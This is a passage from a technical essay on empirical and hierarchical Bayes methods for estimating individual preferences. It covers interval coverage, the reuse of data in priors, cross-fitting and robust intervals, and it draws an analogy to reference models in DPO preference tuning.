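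Yoshimori and Lahiri wanted the bootstrap's accuracy without the simulation. They kept the plug-in interval but used a slightly inflated estimate of A for each district, calculated to cancel the largest part of the coverage error. Coverage was between 95.0 and 95.6 per cent in the simpler settings, and the intervals are always shorter than those from raw scores. In the hardest case, though, their intervals covered 98 per cent with an average length of 6.9, while the bootstrap intervals covered 94.7 per cent with an average length of 5.0.

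All these methods treat V as known, which, as Yoshimori and Lahiri point out, makes the stated error too small.

### A prior on the hyperparameters

Hierarchical Bayes deals with the missing term directly through its prior on μ and A, called a hyperprior. With a flat hyperprior, which treats all values of μ and all non-negative values of A as equally likely beforehand, the posterior for B when V = 1 is proportional to

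B^((k−5)/2) × e^(−BS/2), for B between 0 and 1.

Averaging over this curve gives an estimate of 1.07 ± 1.72 for the user at 2 units. A designer might just as reasonably put the flat prior on the standard deviation √A instead of the variance A. This gives more weight to the possibility that people differ only a little, and lowers the estimate to 0.78 ± 1.64.

| Method | Estimate for the user at 2 units | 95 per cent interval |
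|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | ± 1.96 |
| Plug-in posterior | 1.00 | ± 1.39 |
| Morris's interval | 1.00 | ± 1.79 |
| Hierarchical, flat prior on A | 1.07 | ± 1.72 |
| Hierarchical, flat prior on √A | 0.78 | ± 1.64 |

Both hierarchical intervals are much wider than the plug-in interval, so both indicate that the plug-in interval is too narrow. But their centres differ by 0.29, and data from ten users is not enough to determine which is better. With a hundred users and the same B̂, the centres would differ by only about 0.02.

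Datta and Ghosh warn that a hyperprior proportional to 1/A, a common way to express ignorance about a variance A, never yields a valid posterior here. It puts infinite weight on values near zero, which noisy scores can never rule out, so the zero-variance failure returns in another form. A flat prior on A does yield a valid posterior if there are at least four people.

The choice is harder when each person has several preferences. Kass and Natarajan (2006), in *A Default Conjugate Prior for Variance Components in Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, write that there is no standard solution, though others had found that a uniform prior works well for a single variance. The bank study in the previous section estimated 14 tastes per customer, so the hyperprior must cover the population's 14 variances and 91 covariances together. Kass and Natarajan suggest setting the hyperprior's scale from the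 amount of noise in the data.

Few tests use real data. Van der Merwe and colleagues applied the flat hyperprior to the 18 baseball players, and their 90 per cent intervals contained every true average except Thurman Munson's. They also found that the posteriors for extreme players are lopsided, with a longer tail on the side of the player's own early average, because the player may really be that extreme and the system may be shrinking too much. A symmetric interval such as Morris's doesn't reflect this lopsidedness.

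*Rgbp* (2016), a package for the statistics language R, uses improper hyperpriors (whose total probability is infinite) that lead to good coverage in repeated samples. Designers can also use it to check coverage for their own problem, by generating artificial datasets and testing whether its intervals reach the stated level. This test assumes that the prior has the right shape, so it detects errors in the hyperparameters but not in the shape.

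Computation is the other obstacle. In the blog discussion *Actually, I'd just do full Bayes* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends the full hierarchical method when the problem is small enough for it to run fast, but suggests fixed hyperparameters for huge models. Fixing them is sensible if a huge model also has data from a huge number of people for estimating each hyperparameter, which isn't guaranteed.

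### When the two answers converge

If the plug-in and hierarchical posteriors became the same with enough data, a designer with plenty of data could use the one that takes less computation. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo, 2012) studies when this happens. It considers a single unknown θ as data about it accumulate, and estimates the prior's hyperparameters from that same data, usually by choosing the values that make the data most probable.

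They distinguish two kinds of agreement. In the weaker kind, the two posteriors eventually give the same average for any bounded, continuous function of θ. This happens exactly when the empirical Bayes posterior concentrates on the truth, whatever the truth is. In the stronger kind, the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event shrinks to zero. A designer who cares about stated uncertainty needs the stronger kind, because two posteriors can both concentrate on the truth while one is far narrower than the other.

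Strong agreement between the empirical Bayes posterior and an ordinary Bayesian one depends on how much density the family of priors can place on the true value. If that density has a finite maximum, then under regularity conditions the two posteriors merge, and the fitted hyperparameters approach the values that produce the maximum. If the density has no maximum, the empirical Bayes posterior tends to concentrate too tightly and does not merge with the ordinary one.

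Suppose θ is the weight that a reward function gives to brevity, with a normal prior centred on zero and a variance A that the designer fits. If the true weight is 2, the prior density at 2 is highest when A = 4, so the fitted A approaches 4 and the posteriors merge. If the true weight is 0, the prior density at 0 grows without limit as A shrinks.

In that second case, let the data be n measurements of the weight, each with a variance of 1. The fitted A is the square of their average minus 1/n, or zero if that is negative. When the true weight is 0, the fitted A is zero in 68 per cent of datasets, however large n is. The posterior then puts all its probability on a weight of exactly 0, whereas an ordinary posterior would have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. That certainty is correct if the true weight is 0, but the data can't establish that it is. If the true weight were half of 1/√n,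 the fitted A would still be zero in 62 per cent of datasets, and the posterior would put all its probability on the wrong weight.

The problem gets worse if the designer also fits the centre of the prior. The prior density at the true value then has no maximum, whatever that value is, because the prior can be centred there with no spread. Petrone and colleagues also cite James Scott and James Berger's work on choosing which variables to include in a regression. If the designer fits the prior probability that a variable matters, the estimate can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the system certain that no variable matters or that all of them do.

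Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, extend these results to the cases without a maximum. They prove that the fitted hyperparameters still approach the values that most favour the truth, even when those values describe a prior with no spread. The prior can also lose its spread for only some parameters. One of their examples has 15 regression coefficients, only two of which are truly nonzero, and fits a separate prior variance for each. The fitted variances for those two approach 1, the square of their true value, while those for the other thirteen approach zero.

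They also show that, in the well-behaved cases, empirical Bayes approximates the posterior from the "oracle" prior, the member of the family with the highest density at the truth, and does so faster than the usual normal approximation. This gives some support to the common belief that fitted hyperparameters are better than badly chosen ones. But at small sample sizes the plug-in posterior can differ considerably from a hierarchical one, so it is not a substitute there.

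Both papers set aside systems with many users, each with their own θ. Rizzelli and colleagues stress that with a single θ there is no population and so no true prior to estimate, while users have a real distribution of preferences. For many users, the variance formulas above are the better guide. With a thousand users and B = 0.5, allowing for error in the prior widens the interval for someone 2 units from the mean by only about 0.25 per cent, even though the system still has little information about that person. With ten users, A = 1 and twenty times as much data on each, so that V = 0.05, it widens the interval by only 3 per cent, because the prior then has little effect on the estimate.

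How much too certain the answer is depends on the number of people used to estimate each prior, which can be far smaller than the number who use the system. A developer with ten thousand users who fits a separate prior for every combination of language, age group and topic may have only ten people in some combinations.

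## Using the same answers twice, and how to keep the uses apart

Besides the missing variance, another concern is that when a user's own choices help set the prior, the system uses those choices twice, first to set the prior and then to update it.

Double counting means treating one observation as if it were two independent ones. For an extreme example, suppose an assistant saves its posterior for each user every night and loads it the next morning as the prior. This is ordinary Bayesian learning if the assistant then updates only on the new day's choices. But if a bug makes it replay the user's whole history each morning, the old choices raise its confidence again every day.

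With a flat prior, a score Y with sampling variance V gives a posterior with mean Y and variance V. Using this posterior as the prior for the same score multiplies the bell curve by itself, which leaves the mean at Y but halves the variance to V/2. The 95 per cent interval therefore shrinks from ± 1.96√V to ± 1.39√V. Y is no closer to the truth, so the narrower interval contains the true preference only 83 per cent of the time. After four uses, the variance is V/4 and coverage is 67 per cent.

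If the prior isn't flat, using the answers twice also changes the estimate. After Mara chose the short answer three times, the first designer's system gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers short answers. Updating on the same three choices again raises this to 83 per cent, as if she had chosen the short answer six times.

Empirical Bayes reuses the data much less heavily. With ten users, it estimates a mean and spread from all the scores, and each user contributes only a tenth of the mean. The easiest way to judge whether this counts anything twice is to compare it with the hierarchical posterior, which follows from the rules of probability and uses each observation once.

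### The prior that everyone else implies

Write D₋ᵢ for the data of everyone except person i. A hierarchical model assumes that people's preferences and choices are independent of one another once the hyperparameters η are fixed. Averaging over the other people's preferences gives

P(θᵢ, η | all data) ∝ P(Dᵢ | θᵢ) × P(θᵢ | η) × P(η) ∏ P(Dⱼ | η),

where the product runs over everyone except i. By Bayes' rule, P(η) times that product is proportional to P(η | D₋ᵢ), which is what the other people's data imply about the population. Averaging over η then gives

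P(θᵢ | all data) ∝ P(Dᵢ | θᵢ) × P(θᵢ | D₋ᵢ).

The hierarchical posterior for one person is that person's likelihood times the prior implied by everyone else's data. The person's own data appear only in the likelihood, so they aren't counted twice.

This is consistent with the earlier formula, which averaged P(θᵢ | Dᵢ, η) over P(η | all data), even though Dᵢ appears in both factors. The first factor divides by P(Dᵢ | η) and the second multiplies by it, so the two cancel. The plug-in posterior uses a single η̂ and has no weights, so nothing cancels the influence of Dᵢ on η̂.

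In the ten-user example, the user who scored 2 units above the mean had an estimate of 1.0. Suppose the designer knows that A = 1 and has to estimate only the mean. The other nine users have a mean score of −0.22, so the prior for this user has that mean and a variance of 1.22, which is A plus the uncertainty about the mean. Updating this prior on the score of 2 gives an estimate of exactly 1.0 and a variance of 0.55. The ordinary method, which shrinks the user toward an average that includes the user's own score, also gives 1.0. Its only error is that it understates the variance as 0.50. Including a user in the average is therefore legitimate if the designer also allows for uncertainty about the average.

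The identity offers no such defence in the single-θ problems that Rizzelli and colleagues study, where there is no D₋ᵢ.

### Leaving one person out

To keep the plug-in method, a designer could follow the identity and fit each user's prior to the other users' scores. For the user who scored 2, the other nine scores have a sum of squares of 9.56 around their own mean, so B̂ = 6/9.56 = 0.63. That user's estimate falls from 1.0 to about 0.60.

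The difference of 0.40 does not measure double counting. The two hierarchical answers for this user were 1.07 and 0.78, depending on the hyperprior, and both are above 0.60. A score of 2 is evidence that people vary a lot. Hierarchical Bayes can use this evidence because the prior from the other nine still gives some weight to large values of A, which the user's score then favours. The leave-one-out plug-in discards the evidence by fixing A at 0.59 before using the score.

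Leaving the user out doesn't fix the overconfidence either. The new interval is 0.60 ± 1.20, narrower than the original ± 1.39, because the formula still treats the fitted prior as exact. The opposite happens for a user at the mean. Without that user, the remaining scores look more spread out, so B̂ falls to 0.43 and the interval widens to ± 1.48. Leave-one-out therefore shrinks the estimates for unusual users more and those for typical users less, which is probably the opposite of what most designers want.

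All of this matters less in a larger group. With a hundred users and the same B̂, leaving out the user at 2 moves the estimate from 1.0 to 0.98, and with a thousand users it makes no visible difference.

Leave-one-out priors are more useful for building intervals with a guarantee for each person. A 95 per cent interval consists of the values of θ that a test with a 5 per cent error rate would not reject. The usual test allows 2.5 per cent on each side, but a statistician can divide the 5 per cent differently for each value of θ, and coverage stays at exactly 95 per cent as long as the person's own score does not influence the division. In 1963 John Pratt worked out the division that makes the interval shortest on average under a given prior. In *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, Yu and Hoff (2016) estimate that prior from everyone else's scores. Because the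 estimate is independent of the person's own score, a poor prior makes the intervals longer but does not change their coverage.

For a user at the mean of the ten, this gives ± 1.65 instead of the ± 1.96 from the raw score. For the user at 2, it gives −0.13 to 3.65, which is slightly shorter than the raw interval. A user much further from the mean would get an interval longer than the raw one.

Yu and Hoff tried the method on radon levels in Minnesota homes, with counties in place of people. The ordinary intervals, which use only a county's own data, were wider than the new ones in 77 of 82 counties and 30 per cent wider on average. In a simulation based on the same data, the new intervals had an average width of 1.60, compared with 1.61 for empirical Bayes posterior intervals and 2.28 for the ordinary ones. The new intervals had exact coverage for every county, while coverage of the empirical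 Bayes intervals ranged from 91 to 98 per cent between counties. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, adds that the coverage guarantee holds even if the county means do not follow the assumed bell curve. It does require normal noise within each county.

This method produces an interval rather than a posterior. That is a drawback for value learning, because a system that has to weigh possible preferences against each other needs probabilities for them.

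### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

Reusing the answers becomes a serious problem when the prior has many fitted parts. Suppose the designer predicts each user's prior mean from characteristics such as age and language, using a linear regression with p coefficients fitted to k users. On average, each user's score then has weight p/k in their own prior mean. With ten users, that weight is 1/10 for a simple average and 1/2 for a regression with five coefficients. With ten coefficients, the regression reproduces every score exactly, so the residuals and the estimate of A are zero. The plug-in posterior then puts all its probability on each user's raw score. This is worse than the replaying assistant's error, because that assistant needed many mornings to become so certain.

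Sample splitting prevents this by using one part of the data to fit the prior and another to update on. The designer can split either each person's answers or the people themselves. Splitting each person's answers in half doubles the sampling variance of what remains for the update. With V = 1 and A = 1, even a perfectly known prior would then leave a posterior variance of 0.67 instead of 0.50. Splitting the people keeps all of each person's answers for the update and only makes the prior less accurate. With a hundred users, fitting the prior to fifty of them raises the expected squared error from 0.515 to about 0.53. Splitting people is clearly better unless there are very few of them, because with two groups of five, for example, the designer could hardly estimate a spread at all.

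Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, give a procedure that works with any prediction method:

1. Divide the people into two groups.
2. In the first group, train a model to predict scores from characteristics.
3. In the second group, compare the predictions with the actual scores, average the squared errors and subtract V. The result, or zero if it is negative, is the estimate of A.
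4. Shrink each score in the second group toward its prediction, using that A.
5. Swap the groups and repeat, so that everyone gets an estimate.

The swap in the last step makes this cross-fitting. In the third step, errors on people the model has not seen include both the model's mistakes and real differences between people, so a bad model produces a large A and the system relies on it less. Ignatiadis and Wager prove that with at least five people in each group, and normal noise of equal variance, the estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, however poor the predictions are. This extends the James–Stein result to priors from a black-box model.

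The separation is incomplete. A user's prior mean comes entirely from the other group, but A is estimated from the user's own group, including the user's own score. One shared number does little harm in a large group. The guarantee also concerns squared error, so it doesn't establish that intervals around these estimates would have the right coverage.

Ignatiadis and Wager tested the method on film ratings from the MovieLens website. They used ratings from a random 10 per cent of users to estimate each film's average rating among the other 90 per cent. Predictions from genre, release year and number of ratings were the least accurate, and the films' raw averages did somewhat better. Shrinking those averages toward the overall mean was much more accurate, and the cross-fitted method was the most accurate. The difference between the last two methods was easy to see for 253 films tagged as both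 horror and science fiction. When such a film had few ratings, ordinary shrinkage usually raised its estimate toward the overall mean, while the cross-fitted method lowered it because films of this kind tend to get poor ratings.

Cross-fitting usually recovers the data that a single split wastes, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Each group both supplies a prior and receives one, so the two groups' results are no longer independent. Two papers on treatment effects describe the same tradeoff. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) shows that cross-fitting can recover the factor of two lost by splitting, under extra regularity conditions. In *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024), intervals based on a single split have guaranteed coverage at any sample size, while cross-fitted intervals have it only in the limit of large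 samples.

### Testing each possible preference on held-out data

Nguyen and Gupta (2023), in *Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods*, get a guarantee for each person at any sample size and with almost any choice model. They adapt a general technique called universal inference. The designer fits the hyperparameters without person i, calls the result η̂₋ᵢ, and computes for each possible preference θ

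R(θ) = P(Dᵢ | η̂₋ᵢ) / P(Dᵢ | θ).

The numerator of R(θ) measures how well the population prior predicted this person's data, and the denominator measures how well the preference θ predicts them. The 95 per cent set contains every θ for which R(θ) is at most 20.

If θ is the person's true preference, each possible dataset Dᵢ occurs with probability P(Dᵢ | θ). Averaging R(θ) over the datasets therefore cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of P(Dᵢ | η̂₋ᵢ), which is 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can exceed 20 at most one time in twenty, so the set excludes the true preference at most 5 per cent of the time. The sum is guaranteed to be 1 only because η̂₋ᵢ doesn't depend on Dᵢ. The proof relies on the choice model, but it doesn't require the fitted prior to be right.

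Suppose the first designer's prior had come from users other than Mara. Her three short choices have a probability of 0.165 under that prior and 0.019 if she prefers long answers, a ratio of about 8.5. The set therefore has to keep the possibility that she prefers long answers, along with the other two possibilities. Five short choices would raise the ratio to about 48, and the set would then exclude the possibility that she prefers long answers.

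The sets are very cautious. In the normal model with V = 1, the rule becomes

(Y − θ)² ≤ 2 ln 20 + ln(1 + Â) + (Y − μ̂)²/(1 + Â),

with μ̂ and Â fitted to everyone else. The right-hand side is never below 5.99, so the interval is at least ± 2.45. A user's raw score alone gives ± 1.96 with exact coverage. A designer with normal scores would therefore do better to ignore everyone else than to pool people in this way.

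| Method | User who scored 2 | User at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.04 to 3.96 | ± 1.96 |
| Plug-in, prior from all ten | −0.39 to 2.39 | ± 1.39 |
| Plug-in, prior from the other nine | −0.59 to 1.80 | ± 1.48 |
| Pratt's interval, prior from the other nine | −0.13 to 3.65 | ± 1.65 |
| Hold-out ratio, prior from the other nine | −1.09 to 5.09 | ± 2.62 |

In Nguyen and Gupta's simulations of the normal model, the 95 per cent sets contained the true value at least 99.9 per cent of the time and were about twice as wide as Morris-type intervals. (Their printed formula doubles the term ln(1 + Â), which makes the sets somewhat wider than the definition requires.) The method makes more sense for counts or choices, where exact intervals are harder to find. When they applied it to insurance claims by occupation, the ranges were informative for many groups but too wide to be useful for some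 small groups with no claims.

### The reference model in preference tuning

Developers of language models face a version of the same problem on a much larger scale. In the usual method, they train a reward model on human comparisons and then adjust the language model to score well without drifting too far from a starting version, the reference model. The adjusted model is called the policy, and it gives each answer y to a prompt some probability π(y). The policy that best balances reward against drift is

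π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the developer penalises drift. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, the exponential term as the evidence and the policy as the posterior.

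Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the reward and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives

P(a over b) = σ(β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β ln[π(b)/π_ref(b)]).

They then train the policy directly to make the observed comparisons probable.

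The reference is normally a model that the developer has already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. If those examples are separate from the comparisons, no data is reused. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest making one by training on the preferred answers in the comparison data. This brings the reference closer to the model that produced the answers, which the developer doesn't have. The preferred answers are then used twice, first as examples to imitate and again as winners of comparisons.

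Suppose a prompt has only two answers, a and b, and 70 per cent of people prefer a. A reference fitted to the chosen answers gives answer a with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. Updating on the comparisons with β = 1 multiplies these odds by 7/3 again. The policy's odds are therefore 49 to 9, and it gives answer a 84.5 per cent of the time. With a 50–50 reference, it would have given answer a 70 per cent of the time.

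| β | Probability of a, even reference | Probability of a, reference fitted to chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.99% |

At β = 1, fitting the reference to the chosen answers has the same effect as using a uniform reference and halving β. At smaller values, nearly all of the sharpening comes from β, and reusing the answers makes little difference. Developers use small values, though training usually stops well before the policy reaches these limits.

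The 84.5 per cent is how often the policy gives answer a, which need not match the share of people who prefer it. The model's implied estimate of that share is P(a over b) in the DPO formula, where the reference divides out, and in this example it is still 70 per cent. A system could be right to give answer a every time while estimating that 30 per cent of people would rather have b. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that a model should learn about a misconception held by half of all people without repeating it in half of its answers.

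The Bayesian interpretation also fits less closely here than in Mara's case. The term exp(r/β) is not the probability of any observed data, and developers tune β for good results instead of deriving it from a model of noise. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view so far offers little guidance on such settings. Without a real likelihood, there is no correct number of times to count the evidence.

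The policy's probabilities matter more if the developer wants its answers to reflect the spread of opinion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) takes this as the goal and treats any departure from the preference probabilities as a bias. At β = 1 the bias disappears only if the reference gives both answers equal probability. By that standard the fitted reference is harmful, because the policy answers b only 15.5 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of people prefer it.

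The example assumed enough comparisons to estimate the 70 per cent accurately. With fewer comparisons, the implied preference can also be wrong. If there is only one per prompt, a large model can partly memorise the chosen answer, much as the regression with ten coefficients reproduced ten scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implied reward is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference gives a small probability. Training the reference on the winners plausibly gives more of the losers a small probability.

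### Experiments that reuse preference data

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled test in *Pre-DPO*, where they reuse the data on purpose. They train a model with DPO or a related method, use the result as the new reference, and then train the original model again on the same comparisons. In the two-answer example with β = 1 and an even starting reference, the first round would end at 70 per cent and the second at 84.5 per cent.

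They explain the benefit by how much weight each comparison gets during training. In ordinary DPO, the policy and the reference are identical at first, so every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5. A reference that has already learned from the data gives more weight to comparisons it agrees with. If it favours the chosen answer by 2 on the scale inside the logistic function, and the policy is neutral, the starting weight is 0.88. If it favours the rejected answer by 2, the weight is 0.12. Giving less weight to disagreements may help when they are labelling errors, but when they come from people with unusual tastes, the second round of training mostly reinforces the preferences learned in the first.

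The second round raised the length-adjusted win rate by an average of 2.5 points across four models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers. Extra training does not explain the gain, because two ordinary passes of DPO used as much computation as the new method but scored lower on the two smaller models, with 11.0 and 35.2 compared with 12.5 and 39.3.

Pan and colleagues also randomly split a dataset into halves A and B, trained a reference on each, and used each reference with each half.

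| Data for the final training | Plain DPO | Reference from the same half | Reference from the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

Reuse did better both times, even though a reference from the other half adds information from comparisons that the final training doesn't otherwise use. But the advantages are only 1.0 and 0.3 points, with no error bars, so they are weak evidence that reuse helps. They also don't show how reuse affects confidence, because a win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and a model could win more often while its implied preference probabilities became less accurate.

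*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning on target answers, DPO, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. The preferred answers in its DPO pairs are the correct labels or reference texts, so the combined method may well use the same answers in both stages. But the combined method also adds a training stage, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that stage from the effect of any reuse.

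No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of this reuse on calibration. Pan and colleagues' split would be a good starting point. A developer could train one reference model on the preferred answers from half A and another on those from half B, then run DPO on half A with each reference. The developer could then compare the two resulting models' implied preference probabilities with the choices of people who contributed to neither half.

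## People who do not fit the estimated population

The corrections described so far mostly deal with errors in the estimated mean and variance of a population's preferences. Many also assume that preferences follow a bell curve. If preferences don't, a prior with exactly the right mean and variance can still lead the system to wrong conclusions about some of its users.

### One user in twenty

Suppose 95 per cent of an assistant's users have θ = 0, meaning they don't care how long an answer is. The other 5 per cent have θ = 3, a strong preference for short answers. The sampling variance V is 1. The designer knows the population's mean (0.15) and variance (A = 0.05 × 0.95 × 3² = 0.43), but doesn't know that there are two groups. A normal prior with this mean and variance gives a shrinkage factor B of 0.70. Each user's estimate is then 0.30Y + 0.105, with a 95 per cent interval of ± 1.07.

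For a user with θ = 0, the interval misses only if the score is above 3.23 or below −3.93, so it covers 99.9 per cent of the majority. For a user with θ = 3, the interval includes the true value only if the score is at least 6.09, more than three standard deviations above that value, so it covers 0.1 per cent of the minority. Average coverage is 94.9 per cent, so a developer who checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

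Collecting ten times as many choices from each user (V = 0.1) helps, but the interval still covers only 53 per cent of the minority.

The normal prior also gives strange estimates for individual scores. It estimates a preference of 1.00 for a user who scores 3, with an interval from −0.07 to 2.08. No user has a preference of 1, and the interval excludes 3, the most likely value. With the true two-group prior, the odds that this user belongs to the minority are 5 to 95 before the score is considered. A score of 3 is e^4.5, or about 90, times as probable for someone at 3 as for someone at 0, which raises the odds to about 4.7 to 1, a probability of 0.83.

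### When average coverage fails too

Average coverage was close to 95 per cent in this example, but it can be lower in other populations with the same mean and variance. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, calculated that nominal 95 per cent intervals with a normal prior can cover as few as 74 per cent of true values, even when the designer knows the population's mean and variance exactly.

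The figure is easiest to understand when scores are almost all noise, so that B is close to 1. The system then gives everyone nearly the same interval, which runs 1.96 population standard deviations either side of the mean, and misses anyone whose preferences lie outside it. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/1.96² (26 per cent) of any population can lie that far from its mean. In the worst case, 74 per cent of people are at the mean and the rest are just outside the interval.

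With less shrinkage, the interval depends more on each person's own score, and the worst case is less severe. The table assumes V = 1 and a known mean and variance. Its last column gives the interval Armstrong and colleagues propose instead.

| Shrinkage factor B | Lowest possible average coverage, normal prior | Normal-prior interval | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | ± 1.39 | ± 1.63 |
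| 0.7 | 90% | ± 1.07 | ± 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 85% | ± 0.62 | ± 1.15 |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that assuming the wrong shape lowers average coverage by less than 5 percentage points if B is at most 0.7. B may well be higher than that when values are learned from a handful of choices per person.

### Widening the interval for the worst population

The robust interval keeps the usual shrunk estimate as its centre and replaces the multiplier. The calculation has four steps.

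1. Work out the bias. For a person whose true preference lies d units from the mean, shrinkage moves the estimate Bd units too far toward the mean on average. The noise left in the estimate has a standard deviation of (1 − B)√V. Let b be the bias divided by this standard deviation.
2. For a multiplier χ, take the interval to be the estimate ± χ(1 − B)√V. It misses the true preference with probability Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
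3. Find the worst population. Nobody knows an individual's b, but the average of b² across people must equal V/A. Among all populations that satisfy this, find the one whose members the interval misses most often.
4. Increase χ until the interval misses only 5 per cent of people even in that population.

In the two-group example, V/A is 2.34 and χ is 5.28, which gives an interval of ± 1.58. On the same scale, the multiplier for the normal prior is 3.58.

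The designer can narrow the interval by also estimating the population's kurtosis, which rules out some of the worst populations. Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If preferences are normally distributed and B is at most 0.9, the robust interval with both constraints is at most about 11 per cent longer than the normal-prior interval. When B is closer to 1, it can be up to 39 per cent longer.

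These guarantees assume that the designer has enough people to estimate the variance and kurtosis well. Armstrong and colleagues tested smaller samples by simulating 24 populations with 100 to 500 people each. With normal noise, average coverage fell to 79 per cent in the worst population for the normal-prior intervals, but never fell below 91.8 per cent for the robust intervals. With skewed noise and only ten observations per person, the robust intervals' coverage dropped to about 88 per cent. Their method allows for any shape of population but still requires the noise in each score to be roughly normal.

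*Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) instead uses the data to decide how much to guard against outlying areas. With enough areas and no outliers, this protection goes to zero and the intervals become the standard ones.

### Neighbourhoods in the United States

Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to the economists Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren's estimates of how the place where children grow up affects their later income. The data covered 595 commuting zones, groups of places that share a labour market. For each zone, θ is the effect of one more year of childhood there on a child's position in the national income ranking at age 26. Chetty and Hendren estimated θ from families who moved, using the children's ages when they moved. They then shrank each noisy estimate toward a prediction based on the incomes of children who had lived in the zone throughout.

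For children whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income, the average B was about 0.91, so the shape of the population mattered a lot. The estimated kurtosis was in the hundreds, which suggests that a few zones are far from their predictions. The nominal level was 90 per cent.

| 90 per cent interval | Average half-width, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Zone's own estimate | 0.786 |
| Normal prior | 0.123 |
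| Robust | 0.195 |

The robust interval is about ± $160 a year in adult income for each year of childhood, compared with ± $643 for an interval based only on the zone's own estimate. The normal-prior interval is even shorter, but given the estimated variance and kurtosis, its coverage could be as low as 77 per cent. The true effects are unknown, so the data can't show whether coverage was that low. A designer who uses the robust interval still keeps most of the precision gained from pooling.

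### Average coverage and individual coverage

The robust interval has a guarantee only for average coverage, so it does little for the minority in the two-group example.

| Interval | For a user who scores 3 | Coverage of majority | Coverage of minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.04 to 4.96 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Normal prior | −0.07 to 2.08 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Robust | −0.58 to 2.58 | almost 100% | 8% | 95.4% |
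| True two-group prior | 0 to 3 | almost 100% | 96% | 99.8% |

Coverage also varies from person to person when the bell curve is correct. Hoff plots it for a known normal population with A = V = 1. Coverage is 99 per cent for someone whose true preference is at the mean, 78 per cent for someone two standard deviations away, 41 per cent at three and 11 per cent at four. Hoff points out that people often worry most about the outlying cases, such as counties with high radon levels.

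Morris gives an extreme case in which everyone has the same true value except one person, who lies √(kV) away. With a hundred users and V = 1, that person is 10 units from the others. The outlier alone raises the population variance to about 1, so B is about 0.5 and the system estimates that this user is about 5 units from the others. Morris's corrected interval around that estimate is about ± 2, so it misses the true value by about 3 units. Morris thought this case unlikely if preferences come from a bell curve, but a developer usually doesn't know whether they do.

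Armstrong and colleagues defend the average criterion by arguing that anyone who shrinks estimates has already accepted worse results for some people in return for better results overall. The people whose intervals have too little coverage are also nearly the same people whose estimates get worse with shrinkage. With B = 0.5 and V = 1, shrinkage raises the expected error for users more than 1.7 units from the mean, and the robust interval's coverage falls below 95 per cent for users more than 1.6 units away. A developer who objects to the intervals on behalf of these users should therefore object to the estimates too.

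They also point out that if V is known, no method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage for each person can shorten the raw intervals by more than 15 per cent on average. This limit applies to Yu and Hoff's intervals, which keep exact coverage for every county or user. Their larger gain in the radon data was possible because they had to estimate the noise in each county, often from very few homes.

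I would not expect the defence to satisfy a developer who acts only on unusual scores.

 

Suppose the assistant shortens its answers only for users who score above 3. In the two-group example, about 95 per cent of those users belong to the minority, and the normal-prior interval covers only 3 per cent of them. Armstrong and colleagues offer a version of their interval for this case that sets the multiplier using only people whose scores fall in the chosen range.

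### Learning the shape of the population

With the true two-group prior, the interval covered 96 per cent of the minority, so a designer could try to learn the whole shape of the population instead of only its mean and variance. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, does this without assuming a particular family of curves. Each person's interval runs from the estimated 2.5 per cent quantile of the posterior, which is the value that θ falls below with 2.5 per cent probability, to the estimated 97.5 per cent quantile.

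With enough people, the intervals cover 95 per cent of those who share any given score. This is stronger than average coverage over everyone and would prevent the failure among users who score above 3, but it doesn't guarantee 95 per cent coverage within each group. If the minority in the example were one user in a thousand instead of one in twenty, even intervals based on the true prior would cover only 66 per cent of them.

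The shape of the population's distribution is hard to learn because noise blurs it. One can describe the distribution as a sum of waves, where long waves give the broad outline and short waves give the fine detail. When V = 1, noise reduces a wave that repeats every 6.3 units to 61 per cent of its height, one that repeats every 2.1 units to 1 per cent, and one that repeats every 1.6 units to 0.03 per cent. To recover the original, the designer has to magnify the short waves, which magnifies their sampling error by the same factor. The resolution the designer can achieve therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of users, so going from a thousand users to a million improves it by about 41 per cent.

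The posterior mean avoids this problem. If f(Y) is the density of the observed scores and f′(Y) is its slope, then

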